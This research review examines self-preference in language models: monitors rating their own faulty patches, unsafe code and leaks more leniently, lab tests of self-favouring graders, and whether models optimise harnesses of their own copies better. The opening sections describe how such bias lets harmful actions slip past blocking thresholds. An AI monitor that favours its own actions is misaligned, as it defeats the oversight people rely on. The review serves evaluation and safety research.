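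The test can also mislead a developer about where to set the cut-off for blocking an action. Suppose a monitor gives faulty patches in the test set a correctness score of 3 out of 10, and the developer decides to block anything below 5. If the monitor gives its own faulty patches a 6, they will all get through. The developer could repeat the test without noticing, since the monitor would keep giving the test patches a 3. The test can reveal the problem only if it includes actions the model has just generated, in the format the finished system will use.

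### Short tasks and staged harm

We don't know how large the bias is in ordinary use. In the coding tasks, a model wrote one patch and gave one rating, whereas a real agent may work for hours. Its harness may also replace older parts of a long conversation with a summary, and Khullar and colleagues didn't test whether this changes the bias.

Few of the harmful actions arose naturally. The unsafe code followed planted instructions, and the leaks came from a simulation that put the model under pressure. The researchers also left out computer-use cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or did something safer instead, so the remaining cases may overrepresent models that go along with the scenario. But some actions the researchers placed in a model's turn may not have looked like its own, which would make the bias seem smaller than it is.

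Only the patches with test results had an objective standard of correctness. For the security and email tasks, ratings changed with the format, and we have to assume that the stricter rating was the better one. That assumption is safe for a leaked document, but less so for a minor security flaw. The baseline AUROC of 0.99 for the patches suggests that the faulty ones were easy to spot, so the bias could be larger or smaller for subtle bugs.

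The results for other kinds of text are weaker. The researchers attributed ready-made essays to the model rating them, and report that it became more lenient about the essays' harmfulness more often than it became stricter. But their table of average shifts, as labelled, shows seven of the ten models becoming stricter. Either a few large shifts towards strictness outweighed many small ones towards leniency, or the table's signs are reversed.

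### Laboratories' own measurements

Anthropic has a practical reason to measure this kind of leniency. Before it releases a Claude model, it has other Claude models review thousands of transcripts of the new model's behaviour. If the reviewers were lenient towards Claude, the new model would look safer than it is.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the tests it ran on the model, describes a test of whether Claude judges the risk of its own actions too leniently. Claude grades how safely an agent behaved in synthetic transcripts, some of which include unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or giving itself more permissions. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, and the bias is the difference between the two scores. A smaller Claude model that isn't one of the graders produced the transcripts, so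 no grader could recognise its own work in them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts with the Claude label, especially when its system prompt identified it as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured them in three of the four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and could have been due to chance.

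Later models have not become steadily less biased. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude wrote them, but finds no significant bias in Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again finds a clear bias, but of only 0.1 points out of 10.

These effects are small, but the test measures only the influence of a label. It puts the transcript in a new conversation and names its author, and Khullar and colleagues found little bias under those conditions. A model could do well on this test and still be far too lenient when asked about something it has just done. Anthropic's reviewers read real Claude transcripts, and the test also can't show whether a grader would favour those because of their style or content.

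Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present *Bloom*, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to test for a chosen behaviour, runs them on a model and scores the results. One of the behaviours is "self-preferential bias", which means that a model knowingly chooses an option that favours itself when it should be neutral. For example, a model might have to pick the best of several equally good research paper abstracts, one of which is supposedly its own.

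The researchers ran this test on 16 models and looked more closely at four from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, and the ranking matched an earlier one from Anthropic's system card. But Bloom counts how often a model chooses its own option, so it may include choices the model would have made without the label. The system card avoided this problem by measuring how much the choices changed when an option was tied to the model's identity.

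The scoring also relied on Claude Opus 4.1, one of the four models compared, and Bloom told it which model it was scoring. Its scores agreed well with human labels on 40 transcripts covering a range of behaviours (rank correlation 0.86). This suggests it is generally accurate, but 40 transcripts are too few to rule out slight leniency towards Claude.

More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias in Bloom's test, though it made no consistent difference for that model in the code-risk task. Gupta and colleagues found that the bias fell because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because its choices became more even-handed. This probably explains the different results, since Bloom's prompts identify the model's own option, while a follow-up question about a patch doesn't point out any conflict. Declining to judge is of limited use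 in a monitor, because something else then has to decide whether the action goes ahead.

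## Do models improve copies of themselves more than they improve other models?

A model can be a poor judge of its copy's work and still be good at improving the copy. Tests or an answer key usually determine whether an answer is right, so the optimiser model has to work out why the task model failed, then change the prompts or the rest of the harness to make failures less frequent. Some developers believe a model does this best for a copy of itself, because it shares the copy's habits and weaknesses.

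### The optimisation loop

The loop begins when the task model attempts a batch of tasks under its current harness. The software records each attempt in full, including the commands the model ran, their output and the final score. The optimiser model reads these records, looks for the causes of the failures and edits the harness. The task model then tries again. If the score rises, the system keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old version. The loop can repeat for a day or more without anyone intervening.

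In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) had small models solve school mathematics problems and reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read. Gemma 2 9B solved 88% of the problems but scored zero because it wrapped every reply in extra formatting marks that the receiving program couldn't handle. The optimiser, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found this pattern in the records and added a rule against the marks to Gemma's prompt. Gemma's score rose to about 80%.

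An edit can also improve performance on the tasks the optimiser has seen but reduce it on others. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe an optimiser that raised a coding agent's turn limit from 12 to 18. The agent then solved more of the tasks used to find edits but fewer from a separate set, and it used too many tokens, so the system rejected the change. Without a separate set, a developer can't tell whether a gain will carry over to other tasks.

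### The "model empathy" claim

In early April 2026, Kevin Gu announced AutoAgent, an open-source program that runs this loop, in a post on X. Xpod (2026) reposted the full text. According to Gu, a Claude optimiser got better results with a Claude task model than with a GPT one. He attributes this to the optimiser and task model sharing weights, which lets the optimiser recognise the task model's failures from its own tendencies and write a harness that the task model understands. He calls this "model empathy".

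Gu published AutoAgent's scores on two public benchmarks, but none for the two pairings. He also didn't say which versions of Claude and GPT he compared, on which tasks, or how many times. The project's code page, *AutoAgent* by thirdlayer, explains how to run the loop but has no pairing results either. By 4 April, huangserva (2026) was nonetheless citing Gu's claim as support for a principle of harness design. Another note based on the post, *Same-model meta-task pairings outperform cross-model*, suggests that using one model throughout a workflow may work better than mixing several.

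Even if the numbers were public, they couldn't show a self-pairing effect (what remains after subtracting the general quality of each optimiser and each task model). Gu kept the optimiser the same and changed the task model. In the notation of the square table, with the task model first and the optimiser second, the difference between his two results is

$$y_{CC} - y_{GC} = (a_C - a_G) + \gamma$$

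where $a_C$ and $a_G$ are how well Claude and GPT generally do as task models, and $\gamma$ is the self-pairing effect. Suppose Claude solves 60% of the tasks and GPT 50%, whichever model wrote the harness. The Claude pairing then wins by 10 points without any empathy. To find out, Gu would also have to try a GPT optimiser with both task models. If Claude still came out 10 points ahead, the self-pairing effect would be zero.

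Gu tried OpenAI's Codex as an optimiser and found that it worked badly. It stopped improving the harness despite instructions to keep going, and the task agents it built gave up too early. But that may only mean that Codex was a poor optimiser for any task model.

One of AutoAgent's records may count against the claim. Gu describes its 55.1% on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, as the best score for GPT-5, so the task model was presumably GPT-5. The optimiser was likely Claude, given his complaint about Codex, in which case the record came from a pairing of models from different families.

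### Gains and starting points

The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) seems to show a model improving other developers' models more than one from its own family. Claude Opus 4.6 optimised harnesses for three task models on five benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family, gained 11.2 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and the small Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0.

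However, Sonnet started at 83.6%, so it could have gained at most 16.4 points, whereas Qwen started at 53.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to starting scores, not family. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain helps allow for this, and gives the share of its failures that a model stopped making. The table shows both measures, calculated from the paper's scores before and after optimisation and averaged over the five benchmarks.

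| Task model | Average gain | Average share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 points | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3 points | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.7 points | 35% |

The order reverses depending on whether improvement is measured in points gained or as the share of failures fixed, so the same results can support either side. Neither measure is clearly the right one. Counting points favours models that start low, while counting the share of failures fixed penalises a small model if many of its failures are ones no harness could fix.

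The starting scores match in only one comparison. On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of research, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both began at 73.8%. A Claude optimiser raised the score of Sonnet, a model from its own family, by 9.7 points, but didn't raise GPT-5.4's. When the researchers let the system keep several harnesses and choose one for each task, the same optimiser raised GPT-5.4 to 87.4%. GPT-5.4's earlier failure to improve therefore seems to have come from forcing one harness onto very different tasks, not from Claude's inability to understand GPT.

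*HarnessX* can't show whether models improve copies of themselves more than other models, because its only optimiser, Opus 4.6, never served as the task model. The reported gains also use each run's best score on the tasks used for optimisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software issues, GPT-5.4 peaked at 63.6% and fell to 50.9% two rounds later.

### Three models in both roles

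Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, come much closer to the experiment we need, although they weren't studying self-preference. They paired seven optimisers with three task models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. All pairings on a benchmark started from the same harness and used the same tasks, prompts and budget. They fixed the task model's score on each task before the optimiser saw the record of that attempt, so no edit could raise the score on the task that prompted it.

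The tasks were 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, 500 requests from MCP-Atlas that each take several tool calls, and 86 tasks from SkillsBench, which covers areas from data analysis to audio. The three task models also served as optimisers, for themselves and for one another. These were the pass rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Task model | Before optimisation | Optimised by Opus 4.6 | Optimised by Sonnet 4.6 | Optimised by Qwen3-235B |
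|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.0% |

Lin and colleagues don't report a self-pairing effect, so the figures below are a new calculation from their published pass rates. Each figure is the average of the three same-model pairings minus the average of the other six.

| Benchmark | Same model | Different models | Self-pairing effect |
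|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.00% | 63.53% | +0.47 points |
| MCP-Atlas | 48.57% | 49.10% | −0.53 points |
| SkillsBench | 20.53% | 19.58% | +0.95 points |

Using gains instead of final pass rates gives the same differences, because each task model's starting score counts equally on both sides.

All three effects are well within the margin of error. If every attempt at a task were independent, that margin would be about 3 points on each of the two larger benchmarks and about 6 on SkillsBench, where a single task is worth 1.2 points. Weighting the three results by their precision gives a combined effect of 0.1 points, with a margin of error of 1.9. The true margin could be narrower, because the pairings share their tasks, which removes some of the random variation. It could also be wider, because the paper gives only one result per pairing, and a second run of the same optimiser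 might have produced quite a different harness.

We can also check the result by shuffling the pairings, as Żatuchin did with the product descriptions. There are six ways to match three optimisers with three task models. If models improved copies of themselves best, the matching that pairs each optimiser with its own copy should rank first. It ranked second on SWE-bench Verified, fifth on MCP-Atlas and third on SkillsBench.

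Two of the three models, Opus and Sonnet, are Claude models. If a model optimises a relative as well as it optimises a copy of itself, the Opus–Sonnet pairings would raise the average for different models and hide an advantage for copies. On average, the two Claude models scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 points lower on the three benchmarks when each optimised itself than when they optimised each other.

Models might still improve models from their own family more than they improve others. The seven optimisers included three Claude and three Qwen models, which allows a comparison of same-family and cross-family pairings. With the Claude and Qwen task models weighted equally, same-family pairings are 0.9 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, level on MCP-Atlas and 1.4 points ahead on SkillsBench. These differences are also small enough to be chance.

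A square table doesn't fully solve the problem of room for improvement either. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen gained 17 to 19 points under these three optimisers, while the Claude models gained only 2 to 3. Any difference between optimisers therefore shows up mainly in Qwen's results. The positive effect on this benchmark comes entirely from Qwen, which did slightly better with its own edits than with those from Opus or Sonnet. On MCP-Atlas, by contrast, Qwen's edits lowered its own score from 25.0% to 24.3%, while Opus's edits raised it to 29.3%.

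Models could still improve copies of themselves by a point or two more than they improve other models. A larger advantage seems unlikely, at least for these models and tasks, and it would matter far less than the choice of task model. Before any optimisation, Opus's solve rate on the software issues was 53.5 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

Lin and colleagues also looked at what the optimisers wrote. On SkillsBench, the edits were skills, which are written procedures that the task model can load. In one task, Opus 4.6 failed to count events in a data stream correctly because it left out one of the filters. Opus and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from another family, each acted as optimiser and wrote a skill for the task. The two skills prescribed the same five steps, and Opus solved the task with either.

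Task models differ in how often they act on the advice. Qwen3-235B loaded at least one skill in 96% of its attempts but followed the guidance in only 35% of those, compared with 76% for Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether a model had followed a skill, so the gap may partly reflect bias towards Claude, although the researchers hid the models' names. If the gap is mostly real, some models are limited mainly by their ability to follow a procedure through a long task, and an optimiser that understands them better may not help much.

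### Does a stronger optimiser help?

A developer with a weak task model has to choose between a copy of that model and a stronger model as the optimiser. The evidence conflicts on how much the optimiser's strength matters. Lin and colleagues found that it hardly matters. Averaged over the task models, the best and worst optimisers were never more than 3.1 points apart on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, the best optimiser was Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study, with an average gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6.

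Galeone and colleagues found a large difference between optimisers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimiser, Llama 3.1 8B gave a correct and readable answer to 84% of the mathematics problems. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the average was 61%. Across five runs of each optimiser, the standard deviation was less than 1 point for Sonnet and 21.8 points for Haiku. Two of the Haiku runs found prompts about as good as Sonnet's, but the other three ended below 50%, compared with 44% for the simple prompt they started from.

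Part of the explanation is probably that an optimiser needs a minimum level of ability, beyond which more ability adds little. Shah and Kathrotia agree and suggest that models with at least 32 billion weights are good enough for writing prompts and skills. That threshold seems too high for the tasks Lin and colleagues used, where Qwen3.5-9B did well with 9 billion weights, though it is also two years newer than Claude 3 Haiku. The scoring may matter too, because a prompt that fails to fix the JSON format loses nearly every point, whereas a mediocre skill for repairing software may do little harm.

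Galeone and colleagues also tested whether telling the optimiser which model it was optimising improved the results. Normally, the optimiser received the task model's name, family and size. Removing this information lowered the average score by 0.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. None of these task models was a Claude model, so the experiment didn't test an optimiser's knowledge of itself. But it suggests that the failure records contain most of the information an optimiser needs. Gu noticed something similar with AutoAgent, where improvement slowed sharply when the optimiser received only the scores, without the records.

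### Models that rewrite their own harness

Several systems use the same model in both roles. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an early one, an agent that edited its own code and went from solving 17% to 53% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified. This shows that a model can improve its own harness, but another model might have improved it just as much.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, ran the most careful test of this kind. Each of four models started with a 49-line harness that contained little more than a short prompt and a way to run commands. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks. A fresh run of the same model, using the same harness, then read the records of those attempts and rewrote the harness. Xu measured the gains on tasks that the models never saw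 during these rounds.

| Model | Starting harness | Harness the model wrote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 points |

The two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ended up performing about as well as they did in harnesses built by human engineers (Claude Code and Codex, respectively). Gu had reported that letting one agent improve itself "didn't work". The two results may be compatible, because Xu kept solving and optimising in separate runs, and Gu also got good results once he split the roles.

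GPT-5.6 Luna's failure is hard to reconcile with model empathy. In the first round, Luna added a feature that deleted older parts of a long conversation, which could include the user's requests. Runs then grew longer because the model no longer had information it needed. Luna read the records, mistook the longer runs for pointless repetition, and cut the retained history further over the next three rounds, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 6% to 31%. Luna misread the problem even though it had the same weights as the model it was trying to help. Its score also had plenty of room to improve, since the Codex harness raised it by 8.3 points.

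Most of what the successful models added had little to do with their particular habits. In the first round, all four limited the length of command output and shortened old history. The starting harness did neither, so a single long output could end a run. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark outside the loop, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 34% to 90% with its own harness, mainly because search results no longer overflowed its context. An optimiser from another family could probably have found the same fault.

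Some additions did differ between models. Only GPT-5.6 Sol built a review step that clears the conversation before checking the finished work. According to its notes, a second check in the same conversation tends to repeat the reasoning of the first. Xu didn't swap the optimisers, so we can't tell whether differences like this reflect what each task model needed or what each optimiser tends to write.

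In their survey of such systems, Shah and Kathrotia recommend a same-model loop when the task model is already good at programming, and a stronger outside optimiser when it is small or specialised. They base this advice on the models' ability, not on any special understanding between copies. They also report that a harness works best when the loop ran on the model that will later use it. This finding comes from HarnessBank, where a separate optimiser read the task model's failures, so it doesn't show that the optimiser and task model should be the same.

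### What a decisive experiment would need

To settle the question, researchers would need a larger experiment in which every model optimises every model, including a copy of itself. They could use six models, two of similar strength from each of three developers, and start every run from the same harness. They would score the final harness, not the best version along the way, on tasks that no optimiser had seen. Using two models per developer would let them separate the effect of optimising a copy from the effect of optimising another model from the same developer. Choosing task models with similar starting scores would avoid the problem in HarnessX.

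They would also have to repeat each pairing. If the result of a pairing has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from one optimisation run to the next, then with $k$ models and $R$ runs per pairing, the standard error of the self-pairing effect is

$$\text{SE}(\gamma) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{R(k-1)}}$$

Xu repeated the whole process three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scores on single benchmarks had standard deviations of 2.9 to 5.1 points. If five such benchmarks vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. (The average in Xu's runs varied by only 0.4 points, but three runs are too few to rely on that.) With six models and three runs per pairing, the margin of error would then be about 0.9 points for comparing copies with all other models, and about 1.1 for comparing copies with relatives. This would take 108 optimisation runs and a lot of compute, since the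 runs for which HarnessX lists token use took between 43 and 144 million tokens each, on one benchmark.

A smaller experiment could test Gu's explanation directly. Researchers would give every optimiser the same failure records from one task model, without its name, and ask for a single edit. Repeating this with the other task models would show how good each optimiser is in general. If shared weights help a model diagnose its copy, its edits should fix more of the copy's failures than its general skill would predict. The researchers could also measure whether each task model follows instructions from its copy more often than instructions from other models. This would separate the two parts of the empathy claim, because a copy might be no better at finding faults but still better at explaining how to fix them.

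## What can a model know about a copy that it cannot know about another model?

Gu's "model empathy" rests on the idea that two runs on the same weights should expect the same things of an instruction, so both will misread vague wording or a misleading tool name in the same way. The optimiser model can then use its own reading to predict how the task model will interpret the instruction, and so write a better one or foresee a failure. We can call this the shared-prior hypothesis, because a prior is what someone expects before seeing evidence.

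Suppose an agent has a search tool described only as "finds documents". Some models might send it keywords and others a full question. If the tool works only with keywords, an optimiser may not think to add a warning unless it would have sent a full question itself.

Being a copy of the task model may not help the optimiser, for several reasons. The optimiser may react differently because its context contains pages of failure records, while the task model's contains only the task. It may have the same expectations as the task model but be unable to report them. Or it may know exactly how its copy will behave, but gain nothing because the failure records already contain that information.

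### Do other models read a text differently?

Models can reach the same answer for different reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" on a prompt $x$ by its log-odds, then removed one sentence $s$ at a time and recorded the change:

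$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}\mid x) - \log P(\text{no}\mid x), \qquad \Delta\ell = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } s)$$

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in one model's numbers that the other's explained, from 0 to 1. The median pair scored 0.72 for the leanings but only 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence. A model compared with itself would score 1 on both, apart from small random differences. Two 70-billion-weight Llama models from neighbouring releases came close to that, scoring 0.96 for the leanings and 0.83 for the effects of removing a sentence. But two Qwen models of different sizes scored only 0.56 on the second measure, so removing the same sentence can still affect models from the same family differently.

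Models also differ in what a prompt can leave out. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in a prompt to the minimum each of six models needed, then gave each shortened prompt to the other five. Every output still met the task's constraints in only 8 of the 30 pairings. A shortened prompt works only if the model fills the gaps correctly, and the models apparently filled them in different ways. Some prompts left little to fill in, though, and those shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked 96.7% of the time on the other models.

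Shah and Kathrotia say that models using tools differ in how they format the arguments they send, whether they follow instructions about what not to do, and when they stop. On the same benchmark, the best harness for one model family can be worse than other harnesses for another family. The survey also describes three models that started from the same harness and repaired it differently. One added a check that breaks repetitive loops, another added a reviewer for hasty edits, and a third kept the state of the command line between commands. Shah and Kathrotia interpret these repairs as remedies for each model's own habits, but, as with Xu's models, they may only reflect what each model tends to write.

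The first part of the hypothesis therefore looks sound. A copy probably interprets instructions and tools the way the original model does, unlike most other models.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

Sharing a reading helps only if the optimiser can consult it. The best-known evidence that models can do this comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They recorded how one model responded to many prompts, then fine-tuned both that model and a different one to predict these responses. A typical question described a prompt and asked for the second character of the first model's response. Both models learned from the same record, so if the first predicted itself better than the other did, that would suggest it knew something the record didn't contain.

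| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's responses | Accuracy on GPT-4o's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The models averaged 49.0% when predicting themselves and 34.2% when predicting each other, a self-pairing effect of almost 15 points.

The advantage didn't extend to harder questions. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the self-trained and cross-trained models scored about the same, at 74.5% and 76.5%. The method also failed on long outputs, and Binder and colleagues found no clear gain when a model had to coordinate with itself.

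Self-simulation may explain the pattern. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could work out its answer internally and then report the answer's second character. Philosophers may not call this introspection, but it would be just as useful to a supervisor, since another model can't do it. Self-simulation would also explain the failures, because a model probably can't carry out a long task internally before writing anything. Most of the failures an optimiser has to diagnose come from long tasks.

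Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised a different objection. Every model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself best merely because of the similarity. To test this, they gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in grammar. They measured each model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and also asked it which was better. They then calculated $r_{AB}$, the correlation between model A's stated preferences and model B's direct ones. In simplified form, their analysis was

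$$r_{AB} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{sim}(A,B) + \gamma\,[A=B]$$

where $\text{sim}(A,B)$ is how closely the two models' direct preferences agree. If a model has special access to its own preferences, $\gamma$ should be positive. The set included versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training, which made it possible to compare a model with something very close to a copy.

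Similarity mattered, but after the researchers controlled for it, pairs of different models did slightly better than a model paired with itself. The results were much the same when the models had to choose the likelier next word.

This doesn't refute the shared-prior hypothesis, which requires only shared expectations, not private access to them, but it does suggest that a closely related model would do nearly as well as a copy. A more serious problem for the hypothesis is that none of the correlations exceeded 0.25, even within a model. A model's answers to questions about a sentence are only loosely related to the probabilities it uses when writing, so an optimiser may be unable to report the expectations it shares with its copy.

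Binder trained models in self-prediction and Song did not, which may explain part of the difference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a reading that fits both results, in which LLMs model themselves better than they model others because they have the same learned concepts to work with. This doesn't require any awareness of their own processing.

### Is self-knowledge cheaper than a test?

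A second paper by Song, Lederman and colleagues, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), proposes a stricter definition of introspection. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a patient who learns of their fever by reading a thermometer is not introspecting, because anyone else could read it just as reliably.

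Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than one another's, and no better than by guessing.

I expect this test to be unusually hard because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, which leaves the model little to detect. The definition is more useful here than the result. An optimiser can run a task model to find out how it interprets an instruction. Getting the answer through introspection helps only if it takes less compute or is more reliable than running the task model.

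### Knowing where a copy will fail

An optimiser most needs to know when the task model will be wrong. In an experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B learned to predict whether their own and each other's answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, apparently because Qwen knew more of the answers. The researchers then removed the answers from the prompt so that this knowledge would no longer help, and still found little sign that either model had private information about itself.

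*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Probes that used another model's activity did just as well in mathematics, and about as well on factual questions for two of the three models. But full test sets could hide an advantage to using the model's own activity. When two models are both right or both wrong, either one's activity can be used to predict the result, so only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can reveal private knowledge.

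The same holds for broader habits. In one experiment in *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted how often they would show certain behaviours in a set of evaluations. When they had only a general description of an evaluation, their predictions hardly correlated with the results (0.04). With a record of their own past behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.19. But when Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records as an outside analyst, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28. It seems the useful information was in the records and a capable outsider could use it better.

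*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests something closer to an optimiser's work, since an edit to a prompt is useful only if it changes what the model does. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and the other model's. Training improved both, but the model trained on the other's behaviour was as accurate as the one trained on its own. These are small models, so larger ones might behave differently.

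### Explanations

The evidence for self-knowledge is stronger when models explain their own computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features represent, how their internal activity affects the output, and which words of a prompt influenced an answer. They used existing tools for analysing models to supply the correct descriptions. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was considerably stronger.

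This is evidence that shared weights can carry useful information. But it took tens of thousands of example explanations to bring that information out, and two of the three tasks concern internal activity that an optimiser doesn't normally have access to. The third task, predicting which words of a prompt matter, is the closest to what an optimiser does.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's behaviour, written in ordinary language, helped a predictor from an unrelated family anticipate what the model would do. The model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even when the other models were stronger. Some of the models might have drawn on their own written reasoning, which an outsider couldn't see, but the Gemma 3 models showed the advantage too, and they don't reason before answering.

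Self-knowledge helped here but not in the experiment with Qwen and Llama, possibly because the outside explainers here had seen only the model's inputs and outputs, while the outside predictors in that experiment had trained on many examples of the other model's behaviour. If so, self-knowledge may be most useful when data about the task model is scarce. This can't be the whole explanation, because Binder's outside predictors also had training data and still did worse.

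### Prompts fit models

If models interpret instructions differently, a prompt developed on one model should work less well on another. Chlenski and colleagues swapped prompts among their eleven models on a difficult test of whether a statement follows from a passage. Scores fell by 1.4 points on average when the prompt came from another model. One model's prompt could also work on a second model even when the second model's prompt did not work on the first.

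Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, found that moving a prompt from one model to another often helps. They took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it to the others, then compared how many chess puzzles each model solved with the new prompt and with a plain one-sentence instruction. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two changed nothing. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

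How much a prompt helped its own model was a poor predictor of how much it helped other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles with Jev's prompt, compared with 16.3% with the best method applied to DeepSeek directly.

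Comparing a model's own prompt with prompts from other models isolates the effect of fit. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested prompts based on four models' reasoning on programming problems. A model gained 3.5 points on average from the prompt based on its own reasoning and 1.3 from the others. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports a similar loss in creative writing. Prompts from two other models increased the variety of the small Qwen3-1.7B's writing only about two-thirds as much as its own prompts did.

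The method used to search for prompts can matter more than whether a prompt was tuned on the model that uses it. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), a model that answers questions about images scored 75.0 with a prompt tuned on itself and between 71.5 and 73.1 with prompts tuned on three other models. All of these scores beat the 70.3 it reached when a rival method tuned a prompt on it directly.

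The most detailed case comes from Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. Their models had to correct the grammar of sentences by English learners while changing as little as possible. The score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's corrections that are right, with recall $R$, the share of errors it corrects, and gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

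All four models began with the same prompt. The researchers then tuned a separate version of the prompt on each model and tested every version on every model.

| Model | Starting prompt | Tuned on Qwen3-8B | Tuned on GPT-4.1 mini | Tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tuned on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.74 | 52.28 | 42.24 | 45.52 | 23.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.80 | 54.92 | 57.40 | 56.97 | 54.13 |
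| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.56 | 58.52 | 58.04 | 59.47 | 58.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.23 | 56.66 | 58.17 | 58.22 | 59.04 |

Every model scored highest with its own version, averaging 4.9 points more than with the other models' versions. Qwen accounts for most of that gap. Among the three commercial models, the gap is only 1.3 points, and each score comes from a single run.

Qwen fell from 52.28 to 23.64 with Gemini's prompt, fairly clearly because the prompt discouraged changes and Qwen was already making too few. With the starting prompt, Gemini corrected 53% of the errors but also changed a lot of text that was already right, so its tuned prompt included warnings against changing too much. Qwen corrected only 30% of the errors with the starting prompt and 7% with Gemini's, while its precision hardly changed.

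Batch size may account for some of the drop. Qwen handled five sentences at a time with its own prompt and 15 with the others, and it corrects less as the batch grows. But Qwen still scored above 42 with the GPT and Claude prompts, which also used batches of 15.

### Who has to write the prompt?

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all four versions of the prompt in the grammar table, and none of the four models was a copy of it. The table therefore doesn't support model empathy, even though each model does best with "its own" prompt. The only model related to Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 1.9 points from tuning, while Gemini gained 3.8.

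Opus achieved the fit by testing. It looked at the errors a model made, proposed one change, and kept it only if that model's score rose, with occasional guidance from a researcher. It tried about a hundred candidates per model, and the results were quite different. For GPT, it dropped a list of 25 kinds of error and kept two narrow rules. For Claude, it kept the whole list and added rules on punctuation. For Qwen, the largest gain came from presenting the worked examples as a chat between a user and an assistant. Opus could find this from the scores without having to predict it.

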